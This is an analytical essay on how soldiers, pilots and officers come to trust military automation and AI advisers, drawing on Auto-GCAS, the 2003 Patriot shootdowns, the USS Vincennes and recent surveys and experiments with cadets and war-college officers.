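An F-16 pilot can pass out in a hard turn, or lose track of which way is up, and fly a working aircraft into the ground. When the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) detects an imminent crash, it takes over, levels the wings, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and returns control to the pilot. The US Air Force put it into the fleet in September 2014 (Lachance, 2015, *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems*). Pilots can switch the system off, so it protects them only if they leave it on.

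For *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base. The pilots cared most that the system did not take over when they didn't need it. Fighter pilots sometimes fly close to the ground on purpose, and they did not want the system to interrupt them.

Engineers had prepared for this by measuring how long pilots would wait before pulling up from a dive towards terrain. The pilots pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort and rated their anxiety. The ratings helped to show whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. The "nuisance budget" is the time between that limit and the last moment at which the hardest possible pull-up would still clear the ground. If the budget is 1.5 seconds, pilots will find the system a nuisance when it acts three seconds before the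 last possible moment, but will feel that it stepped in only when it had to if it acts one second before.

False alarms matter so much partly because real emergencies are rare. For example, if one flight in 50,000 would crash into the ground without the system, and the system took over needlessly on one flight in 1,000, there would be about 50 needless takeovers for every crash prevented. Nearly every pilot who had experienced a takeover would have experienced a needless one, even if the system prevented almost every crash.

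The test pilots had also seen the system work reliably in testing, and its pull-up was the one they had learned to fly themselves. Two arrows on their display, called chevrons, moved together as a takeover approached, so the pilots could predict it. This experience is close to joint training in the strict sense. But the test pilots were part of the development programme, and 15 interviews cannot show which of these influences mattered most.

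### How trust spread through the squadrons

Ordinary F-16 pilots had less experience with the system. *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) summarises surveys and interviews with them from 2015 to 2018.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots surveyed | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Pilots interviewed | 168 | 131 | 103 |
| Had experienced a takeover | about 10% | about 20% | about 34% |
| Trust, as Lyons describes it | Highly variable, "moderate at best" | Moderate to high | Very high and universal |

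In the first year, many pilots knew little about Auto-GCAS, and it made some early errors. Some units flew with it off, or turned it off for formation flights. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) found that pilots who trusted the system often blamed its faults on hardware. This would be reasonable if the fault came from a broken sensor that mechanics could replace, but knowing the cause would not help a pilot who was about to hit the ground.

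Stories of saves raised trust considerably. The system got credit for its first save in early 2015, over Syria. Thuloweit, in *416th FLTS testers meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, reports that in 2016 it rescued an unconscious student pilot from an allied country, who later met the testers at Edwards. Jackman (2016), in *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot*, describes the cockpit video of what was then the fourth confirmed save. Lyons calls this video the "tipping point" for trust among pilots.

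By the third year, about two thirds of the pilots had still never experienced a takeover, yet Lyons describes trust as universal. Most pilots must therefore have come to trust the system for other reasons, likely including the videos and practice. In training, instructors had pilots use a related function that starts the automatic recovery when the pilot presses a switch. This let pilots feel the manoeuvre without nearly crashing, but it could not show them whether the system would detect a real emergency.

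A video of a save is good evidence that the system can rescue an unconscious pilot, but it does not show how often it fails to do so. The designers aimed to prevent up to 98 percent of the kinds of past crashes, so some pilots would still die even if the system worked as designed. To judge the system fairly, a squadron would need to hear about the crashes it did not prevent as well as the rescues.

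The growth in trust also had several causes that nobody can now separate. The researchers passed their results to engineers, who improved the system, while the Air Force added it to the pilots' curriculum and the number of saves grew. Each year's sample was smaller than the last, and the pilots who stopped answering may have been less enthusiastic about the system. Still, trust kept rising even though a new kind of needless takeover appeared in the second year. Lyons thinks this was because pilots could understand these takeovers, predict them and do something about them. That agrees with the laboratory evidence that expected failures damage trust less than unexpected ones.

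More trust could make pilots take more risks. Lyons, Ho and colleagues warned in 2015 that pilots might use the chevrons to fly closer to the ground. By the third year, squadrons were using them in training and operations for strafing, in which a pilot dives to fire at targets on the ground. Perhaps the pilots were using better information sensibly. The Air Force could investigate this by comparing how low pilots flew on similar strafing runs before and after they got the system.

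In *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023) use a precedent from driving to warn armed forces. In one study they describe, drivers with anti-lock brakes drove faster and closer to the car in front.

### Patriot crews who trusted the system

Auto-GCAS requires very little judgement from pilots, who can fly as they always have. Crews of the US Army's Patriot missile system have a harder job, because they may have to decide within seconds whether the system has identified a target correctly.

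On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. In a second incident, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry report, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, found that training contributed to the loss of the jet. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats, but not false alarms or the particular threats they would meet in Iraq. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

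The US Army's inquiry reached a similar conclusion. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, had access to the inquiry's reports when he investigated the shootings. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) quotes the inquiry's criticism of "rote drills" and its view that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews with such limited training. Earlier tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the operators' training did not include this information. Crews had good reason to feel competent because they passed their drills, but the drills did not cover the situation in which the Tornado's crew was killed.

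Patriot officers had also lost some of the skills they needed to check the system. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) quotes an Army briefing that attributes this to 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles, during which officers' ability to keep track of friendly and enemy aircraft "atrophied".

The British inquiry estimated that the crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute to act, but Hawley gives less than ten seconds. The difference matters for training because a minute would have let the crew watch the flight path and question the classification. If they had less than ten seconds, they could do little more than follow a habit, so better preparation would have had to include safer settings and rules for firing.

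The F/A-18 shooting shows that distrust alone does not make a crew safe. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before each shot, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. Hawley (2017) reports in *Patriot Wars* that radar interference then made a false ballistic missile appear on the screen. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fires. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor homed in on the F/A-18.

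The officer had either forgotten what the order would do or never known. His commanders had reduced their reliance on the system, but he still misunderstood how it worked. The new procedure also put crews in a situation they had not practised. A drill in which someone gave that order and watched a simulated launcher fire might have prevented the shooting.

### How a rare error became two shots in eleven

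Patriot crews fired at nine real ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably so. By that measure, Patriot was very competent at its assigned task of missile defense.

Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 coalition sorties, or about one in 20,000, but two of its eleven firings, or 18 percent, were at friendly aircraft. There were so many friendly aircraft and so few enemy missiles that even a tiny error rate produced a large share of the targets. Patriot may also have seemed very unlikely to hit a friendly aircraft, and a crew that knew the rate per sortie in advance might have wrongly concluded that a missile reported by the system was almost certainly real.

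Designers had built the automatic mode for heavy missile attacks. If the enemy had launched 900 missiles and the system had made the same two mistakes, 99.8 percent of its firings would have been at real missiles, and the crew would have had much better reason to trust the software. The Defense Science Board notes that the operators "were trained to trust the system's software" for a war quite unlike the one they fought. To judge how far to trust a system, crews therefore need to know how common real targets are as well as how often the system makes mistakes.

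They also need to know which kind of target the system is reporting. Nine of the ten firings at supposed ballistic missiles were at real ones. The only firing at a supposed anti-radiation missile killed two British airmen. One case is too few to estimate a success rate, but it shows that a good record against ballistic missiles is weak evidence of reliability with other kinds of target.

(These figures count only shots, not the warnings that crews rejected, and many of the 41,000 flights may never have come near a Patriot.)

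Training was only part of the explanation. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the Tornado's electronic identification system, which should have marked it as friendly, had failed. The Defense Science Board found that this kind of equipment performed very poorly throughout the war, and that Patriot batteries often could not get other units' information about nearby aircraft. Ding (2024) does not deny that operators made errors, but argues that senior officials and contractors had created much of the risk years earlier through their decisions about how to develop the software. A better-trained crew, a working identification signal or a better display might each have saved the Tornado.

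Later tests suggest that the problem was not limited to the equipment used in 2003. In 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software designed to fix many of the faults, and simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent". The test crews had completed their training without reaching the required standard, so the test could not show how well the software would work with good operators.

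According to Hawley, by 2017 instructors were teaching crews to question the system's classifications, and training included incidents like those of 2003. But courses were not much longer than before, crews still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient, and similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events departed from the script. Hawley is not a neutral judge of the Army's response, because he had warned it about automatic mode in 1992, but his account of the 2003 training agrees closely with the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board.

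### Aegis and the USS *Vincennes*

The US Navy gives its crews finer control over Aegis, the system that tracks and engages threats to many of its warships, than Patriot crews have. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) explains that officers write rules, known as doctrine, for which kinds of target Aegis may engage and how much human approval each engagement requires. The captain has to approve the rules. Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as "mostly an all-or-none operating mode."

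The Navy's approach ought to help officers calibrate their trust in the system. Officers who write a rule for fast, low-flying missiles have to think about what else might fit it, and they can let the system act alone against those missiles without trusting it to recognise aircraft. An Aegis ship also has a team in its combat information centre, whereas two people in a van ran a Patriot battery's engagements in 2003. The Army tried a similar centre for Patriot in the 2006 test, but the crews' poor preparation made the idea hard to judge.

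The comparison does not prove that the Navy's practice is safer, because the two systems do different jobs and nobody has counted their errors under the same conditions. An Aegis cruiser, the USS Vincennes, was also responsible for one of the worst mistakes of this kind when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988.

On 3 July 1988 the USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iranian airliner took off from a nearby airport. The crew took it for an attacking F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian identification code. Crew members had reported that it was descending towards the ship and sending a military code.

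The crew acted against correct data, but there is little sign that they did so out of undertrust, by looking at the altitude, deciding that Aegis was wrong and overruling it. The investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had distorted how crew members read the data. The ship's large screens did not show altitude, so crew members had to compare successive numbers on a small display to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. Ding includes the *Vincennes* among his cases of poor software development.

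If the *Vincennes* crew misread Aegis rather than doubted it, telling them to trust it more would have helped little. To read the altitude correctly while under attack, they needed either a clearer display or enough practice under pressure to make a second check routine. The Patriot crew in Kuwait instead needed to question its system's classification, which was wrong. According to Hawley, specialists discussed the *Vincennes* widely, but the Army's studies of how people operated Patriot did not mention it.

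### Attachment to bomb-disposal robots

Bomb-disposal teams have used robots for years to inspect and disarm explosives from a distance, and they often work much more closely with them than a missile crew does with its software. For *The Quiet Professional*, Carpenter (2013) interviewed 23 current or former US military bomb-disposal personnel about the robots they used every day.

Some team members ascribed human traits to their robots but did not hold them to the expectations they had of human teammates. In this specialty, each person counts as an expert, and team members often advise their leader during a mission. A robot steered by a person cannot give such advice, even if the team is fond of it.

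Attachment is therefore a poor measure of trust in a robot's competence. A technician may like a robot that has survived many bombs while knowing that its arm sticks in the cold, or rely on a new robot that he doesn't care about. A researcher could separate attachment from trust by asking him how likely the robot is to finish the job, and then how he would feel if it didn't come back.

Attachment to a robot could still affect decisions. The bomb disposal soldier who ran under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot risked his life for a machine meant to keep people out of danger. A technician might also hesitate to send a favourite robot towards a bomb, and that hesitation would look like distrust to someone reading a record of his behaviour.

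Carpenter's study cannot show how common such feelings are, because she recruited volunteers partly through social media groups, and people with a good story about their robot may have been more likely to reply. She also did not compare them with newcomers, so the interviews do not establish that long use caused the attachment. Operators steered these robots much of the time, so their confidence in a robot was partly confidence in their own driving.

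### What operators have to learn

US policy requires training for people who use autonomous weapons but leaves much of the training's content open. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on these weapons, dates from 2012 and was revised in January 2023. The revised directive calls for training and procedures that help operators and commanders understand what a weapon's autonomy can and can't do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes with it.

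The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched the following month, covers military AI more broadly. It is not legally binding, but it asks governments to train the people who use these systems or approve their use. The training should teach them the systems' limits well enough that they can make sound decisions in context, and it should reduce the risk of automation bias.

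Neither document sets a minimum number of hours or a test that operators must pass. For about 20 years, Patriot and similar systems had to remain under "positive human control", a requirement that Hawley says nobody clearly defined. Officials could claim to meet it with little more than "a warm body" at the controls. This history suggests that a unit could claim to have taught a robot's limits by handing out a list of them. The spacecraft experiment by Bahner and colleagues gives reason to doubt that a list would be enough.

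Christianson and colleagues, two of them serving US officers, want operators to learn about their own weaknesses too, such as the tendency to take more risks with equipment that makes them feel safe. They recommend introducing AI gradually and monitoring operators as well as machines, much as the services already re-examine aircrew throughout their careers. Their article is an opinion piece and does not test the idea. Regular checks would, however, catch any operators who stop paying attention after months of good performance by the machine, which a single course before deployment cannot do.

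The Army is now making work with unmanned systems part of ordinary soldiering. The "new basics" in the 2nd Cavalry Regiment include operating drones, defending against them and using unmanned ground vehicles, according to *US soldiers must train on ‘new basics’ of unmanned systems, officials say* (Stassis, October 2026). Officials want a common standard for all soldiers. Fewer soldiers should then encounter their first robot on a mission, as many of the West Point cadets did with Spot. But a soldier can learn to operate a drone without learning when its software is likely to be wrong, so a common standard would need to test both.

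The Air Force set up an Experimental Operations Unit at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada to work out how pilots should fight alongside uncrewed aircraft. The Air Force faces a related problem with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. Tucker (2026) reports in *Will airmen trust AI?* that making leaders and operators comfortable with agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions. Comfort is a doubtful goal, because the Patriot crews of 2003 were comfortable with their system. Permissions may be more useful, since a commander can let an agent do one task alone and require approval for another, as Aegis captains do with different kinds of target.

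The Army is also creating a specialist job for "robotics technicians". In *The real job of the Army's new 'robotics technicians' is constant adaptation*, Tucker (2026) reports that the head of Special Forces training thinks battlefield autonomy requires more than drone pilots and mechanics. A technician who can adapt a robot between missions could fix a fault within hours of a squad reporting it. But each fix is also a small update, so the technician would need to show the squad leader what had changed before the robot went out again.

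## Surveys of service members

Many soldiers will have an opinion about robots before they receive one. Surveys can measure this initial trust, which is the starting point for training. Surveys are also cheap, so researchers can question hundreds of people instead of a few crews, and they can ask about machines that no army owns yet. However, most respondents have to imagine the machine, and they face no consequences if they imagine it wrongly.

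### Australian cadets and armed robots

In early 2019, more than 800 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy answered a survey about going to war alongside robots. Nearly all were between 18 and 24 years old. Galliott and Wyatt (2020), in *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, believed this was the largest survey of military attitudes to the subject at the time.

The cadets said how willing they would be to deploy in a team "involving robots to achieve a combat mission". They answered for four kinds of robot, each more independent than the last. Figures marked "about" are calculated from other figures in the article.

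| What the robot does | Willing or somewhat willing | Uncertain | Unwilling or somewhat unwilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a human to control every function | about 94% | about 3% | 3% |
| Performs some preprogrammed functions itself, under human control | about 87% | 7% | 6% |
| Makes preprogrammed decisions about using force in set areas | 52% | 17% | about 32% |
| Uses force independently, as a fully autonomous weapon | not given | not given | about 47% |

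Willingness fell by about 7 percentage points when the robot gained some independence, and by another 35 when it could decide to use force. The third robot differed from the second in both independence and power to use force, so the answers do not show how much each mattered.

In Galliott and Wyatt's survey of cadets, about 47 percent said they would be unwilling to deploy with fully autonomous weapons. The share was 42 percent in the Navy, 48 percent in the Army and 50 percent in the Air Force. Galliott and Wyatt describe the unwilling as a "significant majority", but they are a majority only if the uncertain cadets are counted with them.

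The cadets also rated how important various risks and benefits were to their views. Over 86 percent rated targeting accuracy as important, and 83 percent rated safety as important. Loss of human control came next at 75.5 percent, compared with 59.4 percent for accountability. Few cared much about saving money. Galliott and Wyatt conclude that perceived safety, accuracy and reliability most influenced willingness to deploy.

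The cadets rated how much accuracy mattered, not how accurate they thought the robots would be, so their answers aren't good evidence for the importance of perceived competence. Fewer than 2 percent called accuracy or safety unimportant to any degree. Because nearly all the cadets cared about these things, that concern can't explain why some would deploy and others would refuse. To test whether perceived competence explains the difference, researchers would have to ask cadets how often they expected the robot to pick the wrong target, then see whether those who expected fewer errors were more willing to deploy.

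Some cadets also seem to have reacted to the survey's wording. Twenty-seven were reluctant to deploy even with a robot under complete human control. Galliott and Wyatt doubt that these cadets would refuse to serve in a unit with remotely controlled gun turrets, which Australian forces already use. Galliott and Wyatt want officer training to include robots at every stage, partly because a platoon commander who distrusts a machine may leave it behind, as some West Point cadets later did with Spot.

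A later book chapter on the survey, by Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka, in *Empirical Data on Attitudes Toward Autonomous Systems*, argues that the cadets were open to working with autonomous systems "under the right conditions". It also warns of moral deskilling, in which soldiers lose the ability to make moral judgements because machines make more of the decisions.

### What US officers want from a machine

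Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College used a conjoint experiment, which is a better method for finding out which features of a system matter. In this kind of experiment, people rate descriptions whose features vary at random, so the researcher can work out how much each feature changes the ratings.

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment from October 2023 with officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges. The services draw their generals and admirals from the ranks of these officers. The officers imagined a large war in which the Army used a new AI-enabled technology against a powerful enemy. Each officer rated nine versions of the technology from "strong distrust" to "strong trust". Nearly 100 officers gave usable answers, for a total of more than 800 ratings.

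Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, so a change of 0.11 is a little under half a point on the original five-point scale.

| Feature | Comparison | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Maximum instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| Control | Fully autonomous instead of shared with a human | −0.09 |
| Purpose | Gathering intelligence instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| Civilian deaths | The most instead of 0–2 | −0.31 |
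| Contribution to the mission | High instead of medium | +0.05 |
| Regulation | International instead of none | +0.09 |

The descriptions also varied in how many friendly soldiers the technology saved, and trust was lower when it saved very few. Trust did not clearly depend on whether the technology worked on the ground, in the air or in space, or on which other countries had it.

Officers were especially wary of fully autonomous systems that carried out strikes, but they trusted a system that shared control with a human more than a manually operated one.

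The result for precision is the most useful one here. Lushenko assigned precision at random, so we can be fairly confident that hearing a system was more precise made officers report more trust in it. The effect of civilian deaths was nearly three times as large, but the table does not show that deaths mattered that much more than precision. The number of deaths ranged from almost none to a massacre, while precision ranged only from moderate to maximum. A wider range for precision would probably have produced a larger effect.

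It is also unclear whether the officers were always rating trust. The descriptions told them what the technology had achieved and how many people it had killed, which left little uncertainty about its performance. An officer who reads that a system kills a thousand civilians may tick "strong distrust" to express disapproval, while fully expecting the system to do the same again. The effect of international regulation raises the same doubt, since a treaty doesn't make a sensor more accurate. One officer explained that international oversight would help to ensure compliance with international law, which is more a reason to approve of a system than to expect it to work.

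The experiment's scenario concerned an army using a new technology in battle, so the results are better read as evidence about trust in AI on the battlefield. Lushenko's earlier account for the Modern War Institute likewise describes the experiment as a study of partnering with machines on the battlefield. The 2026 article, however, presents the results as evidence about trust in AI for strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis.

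Lushenko repeated the experiment the following month with nearly 500 university students training to become officers. The students trusted the technology more than the senior officers did, and were more willing to accept a less accurate system, particularly if it contributed a lot to the mission. This may be because they had seen fewer machines fail, but they were also decades younger than many of the officers, so age could also explain the difference.

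In another experiment at the war colleges, reported in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, Lushenko (2023) asked officers about support as well as trust. The experiment varied whether the AI made tactical or strategic decisions and whether a human or a machine oversaw it. A comparison group read a description that specified neither. Officers trusted AI least when it made strategic decisions under machine oversight, 18.8 percent less than the comparison group did. When a human oversaw the strategic decisions, trust was 10.5 percent lower than in the comparison group.

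Officers supported tactical AI under machine oversight significantly more than they trusted it. Lushenko calls this a serious problem and suggests that officers may feel obliged to accept forms of warfare that they don't believe in. An army that surveyed only officers' support for such a system could therefore overestimate their trust in it.

### Cadets who resisted bad advice

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by giving people a task and recording what they do. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a May 2025 study in which 236 West Point cadets identified aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tails. The cadets began with five untimed practice pictures and learned after each one whether they were right. They then had 10 or 7 seconds to identify the aircraft in each of ten more pictures, with parts of the aircraft obscured.

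After giving a first answer, cadets usually saw a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and they could then change their answer. The recommendation came with a note that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or was still undergoing it. The researchers randomly varied the source, the note and whether the advice was right.

For comparison, Kahn and colleagues used data from an identical experiment that Horowitz and Kahn ran in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries. They selected the 702 respondents who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

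The main results come from the five easier pictures, in which people could see enough to check the advice for themselves.

| | West Point cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong advice ("automation bias") | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch to right advice ("algorithm aversion") | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of switching when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

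The percentages for automation bias are low partly because they include cases where the advice was right, so nobody could make this error. The last row covers only cases where the advice was wrong and adjusts for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI. On either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did.

The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to believe. The AI was right about half the time, so the cadets received correct advice in roughly 258 cases. If they rejected it in 229 of those, they did so 89 percent of the time, even on the easier pictures. The count seems to include people who were right from the start. A cadet who answers "enemy", sees that the AI gave the same answer and keeps his own has not rejected its advice. The similar figures for cadets and the public are therefore weak evidence that the two groups were equally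 averse to algorithms.

Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from participants' confidence in their own first answers. Neither group treated the algorithm significantly differently from the human analyst, so there is little sign that anyone objected to algorithms in particular.

The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the note described the adviser as extensively tested, while the public switched about equally often either way. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Preferring a tested adviser is sensible, but in this experiment "tested" advisers were right no more often than the others, so the cadets who believed the note gained nothing by it. A manufacturer's brochure could have the same effect on a squad leader who has never seen the robot work.

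### Did training make the difference?

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's military and AI training probably helped the cadets, but say they cannot prove it. The Defense One headline *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* overstates the study's findings. Horowitz was more cautious, telling the outlet that training "could be effective" and that the cadets' training was probably not representative of the military.

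The cadets and the public differed in many ways besides training. West Point selects its students, and they have chosen a career in which misidentifying an aircraft could kill someone. All the cadets attended an American academy, while the public came from nine countries. The cadets were also more likely to be men and to have studied science or engineering.

The cadets were also much better at the task. In practice they identified 77 percent of the aircraft, compared with 52 percent for the public, which is about what guessing would produce with two possible answers. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, even from an adviser they don't particularly trust. The researchers still found a gap after adjusting for practice scores, but five pictures are too few to measure skill well. A cadet who would get 77 percent right in the long run could easily score three or five out of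 five. The adjustment therefore probably removed only part of the difference in skill.

Motivation may have differed as well. The cadets' course director invited them to take part and offered bonus points worth 0.1 percent of the course for finishing the survey. Although the points didn't depend on their score, the cadets may have tried harder than online respondents.

The public also took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become widely used. People who have caught a chatbot making things up may be slower to accept advice from an algorithm. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying aircraft requires no knowledge of technology and that the average person's understanding of AI had probably not changed much, but they concede that the extra three years partly explain the cadets' greater familiarity with AI.

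After adjusting for the other differences, Kahn and colleagues found no evidence that people who knew more about AI followed bad advice less often, which counts against AI education as the explanation. However, Horowitz and Kahn's original study found a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are the most overconfident. The newer analysis tested for a steady rise or fall with knowledge, so it could have missed a pattern that rises and then falls.

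West Point could test its own training fairly cheaply by randomly assigning cadets to take an AI course in either the autumn or the spring, then giving them all the aircraft task between the two courses. Both groups would have passed the same selection and would do the task on the same day for the same reward.

### When the recommendation is to kill someone

Identifying aircraft on a screen has low stakes, and people may be more suspicious of an algorithm that recommends a strike. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested this with a close copy of an AI system that the military uses to help choose targets. The paper's two experiments involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

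*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes research by Shereshevsky and his co-authors in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. There was no sign of automation bias. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

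The researchers call the gap algorithm aversion, but if the participants suspected that the AI made more mistakes than the officers, their caution may have been good judgement.

Detail may have closed the gap by helping people assess the target, or only by making the AI's recommendation look better supported. Researchers could test this by giving equally detailed support to some bad recommendations and counting how many people still refused them. Shereshevsky himself warns against reading too much into a single study.

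### A robot adviser after three months together

Almost none of the people in these surveys had worked with the system they were judging. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025) reports an exception, an experiment at the US Air Force Academy in which 62 cadets spent three months on simulated command-and-control exercises with an adviser that gathered intelligence and checked targets. The researchers randomly assigned 41 cadets to a robot with a humanlike face and 21 to a human adviser.

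At the end, the cadets faced a moral dilemma about a war in which saving soldiers would mean civilian deaths. They chose among five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. Their adviser then recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, and they chose again. Finally, the adviser recommended minimising civilian deaths instead, and they chose a third time.

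In response to the first recommendation, 20 of the 41 cadets advised by a robot (49 percent) and 10 of the 21 advised by a human (48 percent) changed their choices. After the opposite advice, 28 of those 30 changed their choices again. About two thirds of all the cadets ended with their original choices, and almost all the others ended with choices that protected civilians more than their original ones.

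The robot seems to have been about as persuasive as the human, although the groups were so small that the true difference could be more than 20 percentage points in either direction. The cadets may have been persuaded by the argument in the robot's advice, that fewer people would die, rather than relying on the robot itself. Some cadets might have changed their minds after reading the same argument on a card, but the experiment had no group that did this.

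The cadets' written comments about the robot were often less favourable than their choices suggest. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Another found it "useful for intel, but I do not particularly trust it for advice". This distinction is reasonable, because watching a robot check targets for three months reveals little about its moral judgement.

Like the experiment with Marines at Camp Lejeune, this one cannot show what joint training contributed, because every cadet had three months with an adviser. The researchers say that the training's effect remains unclear. Measuring it would have required a comparison group that first met the robot on the day of the dilemma.

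### Why willingness is a poor guide to reliance

Two cadets who answer "somewhat willing" may be picturing different machines, such as a bomb-disposal robot and a fictional robot from a film. When cadets' answers differ, they may trust the same machine to different degrees, or they may be imagining different machines. Surveying more cadets would not solve this problem, but showing them all the same robot first would help.

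Opinions can also change quickly once people see what a robot does, as the West Point cadets' opinions of Spot did. A survey taken just before their exercises would have predicted poorly how they used the robot.

Service members often can't choose whether to deploy with a robot. An Australian lieutenant who told researchers he was unwilling to deploy with an armed robot would probably still go if ordered. His distrust might then show in smaller decisions, such as how often he checked the robot's targets or whether he kept it at the back of the patrol. The four questions in the Australian survey don't cover these decisions.

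Kahn and colleagues cite reports that, in the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command made extensive use of the Maven Smart System, which helps identify targets and passes information to commanders. Researchers could ask officers who used the system how often they expected its recommendations to be wrong, then compare the answers with how often they rejected recommendations and how often the recommendations were wrong. They could also ask officers who have only read about the system, to see whether using it had made expectations more accurate.
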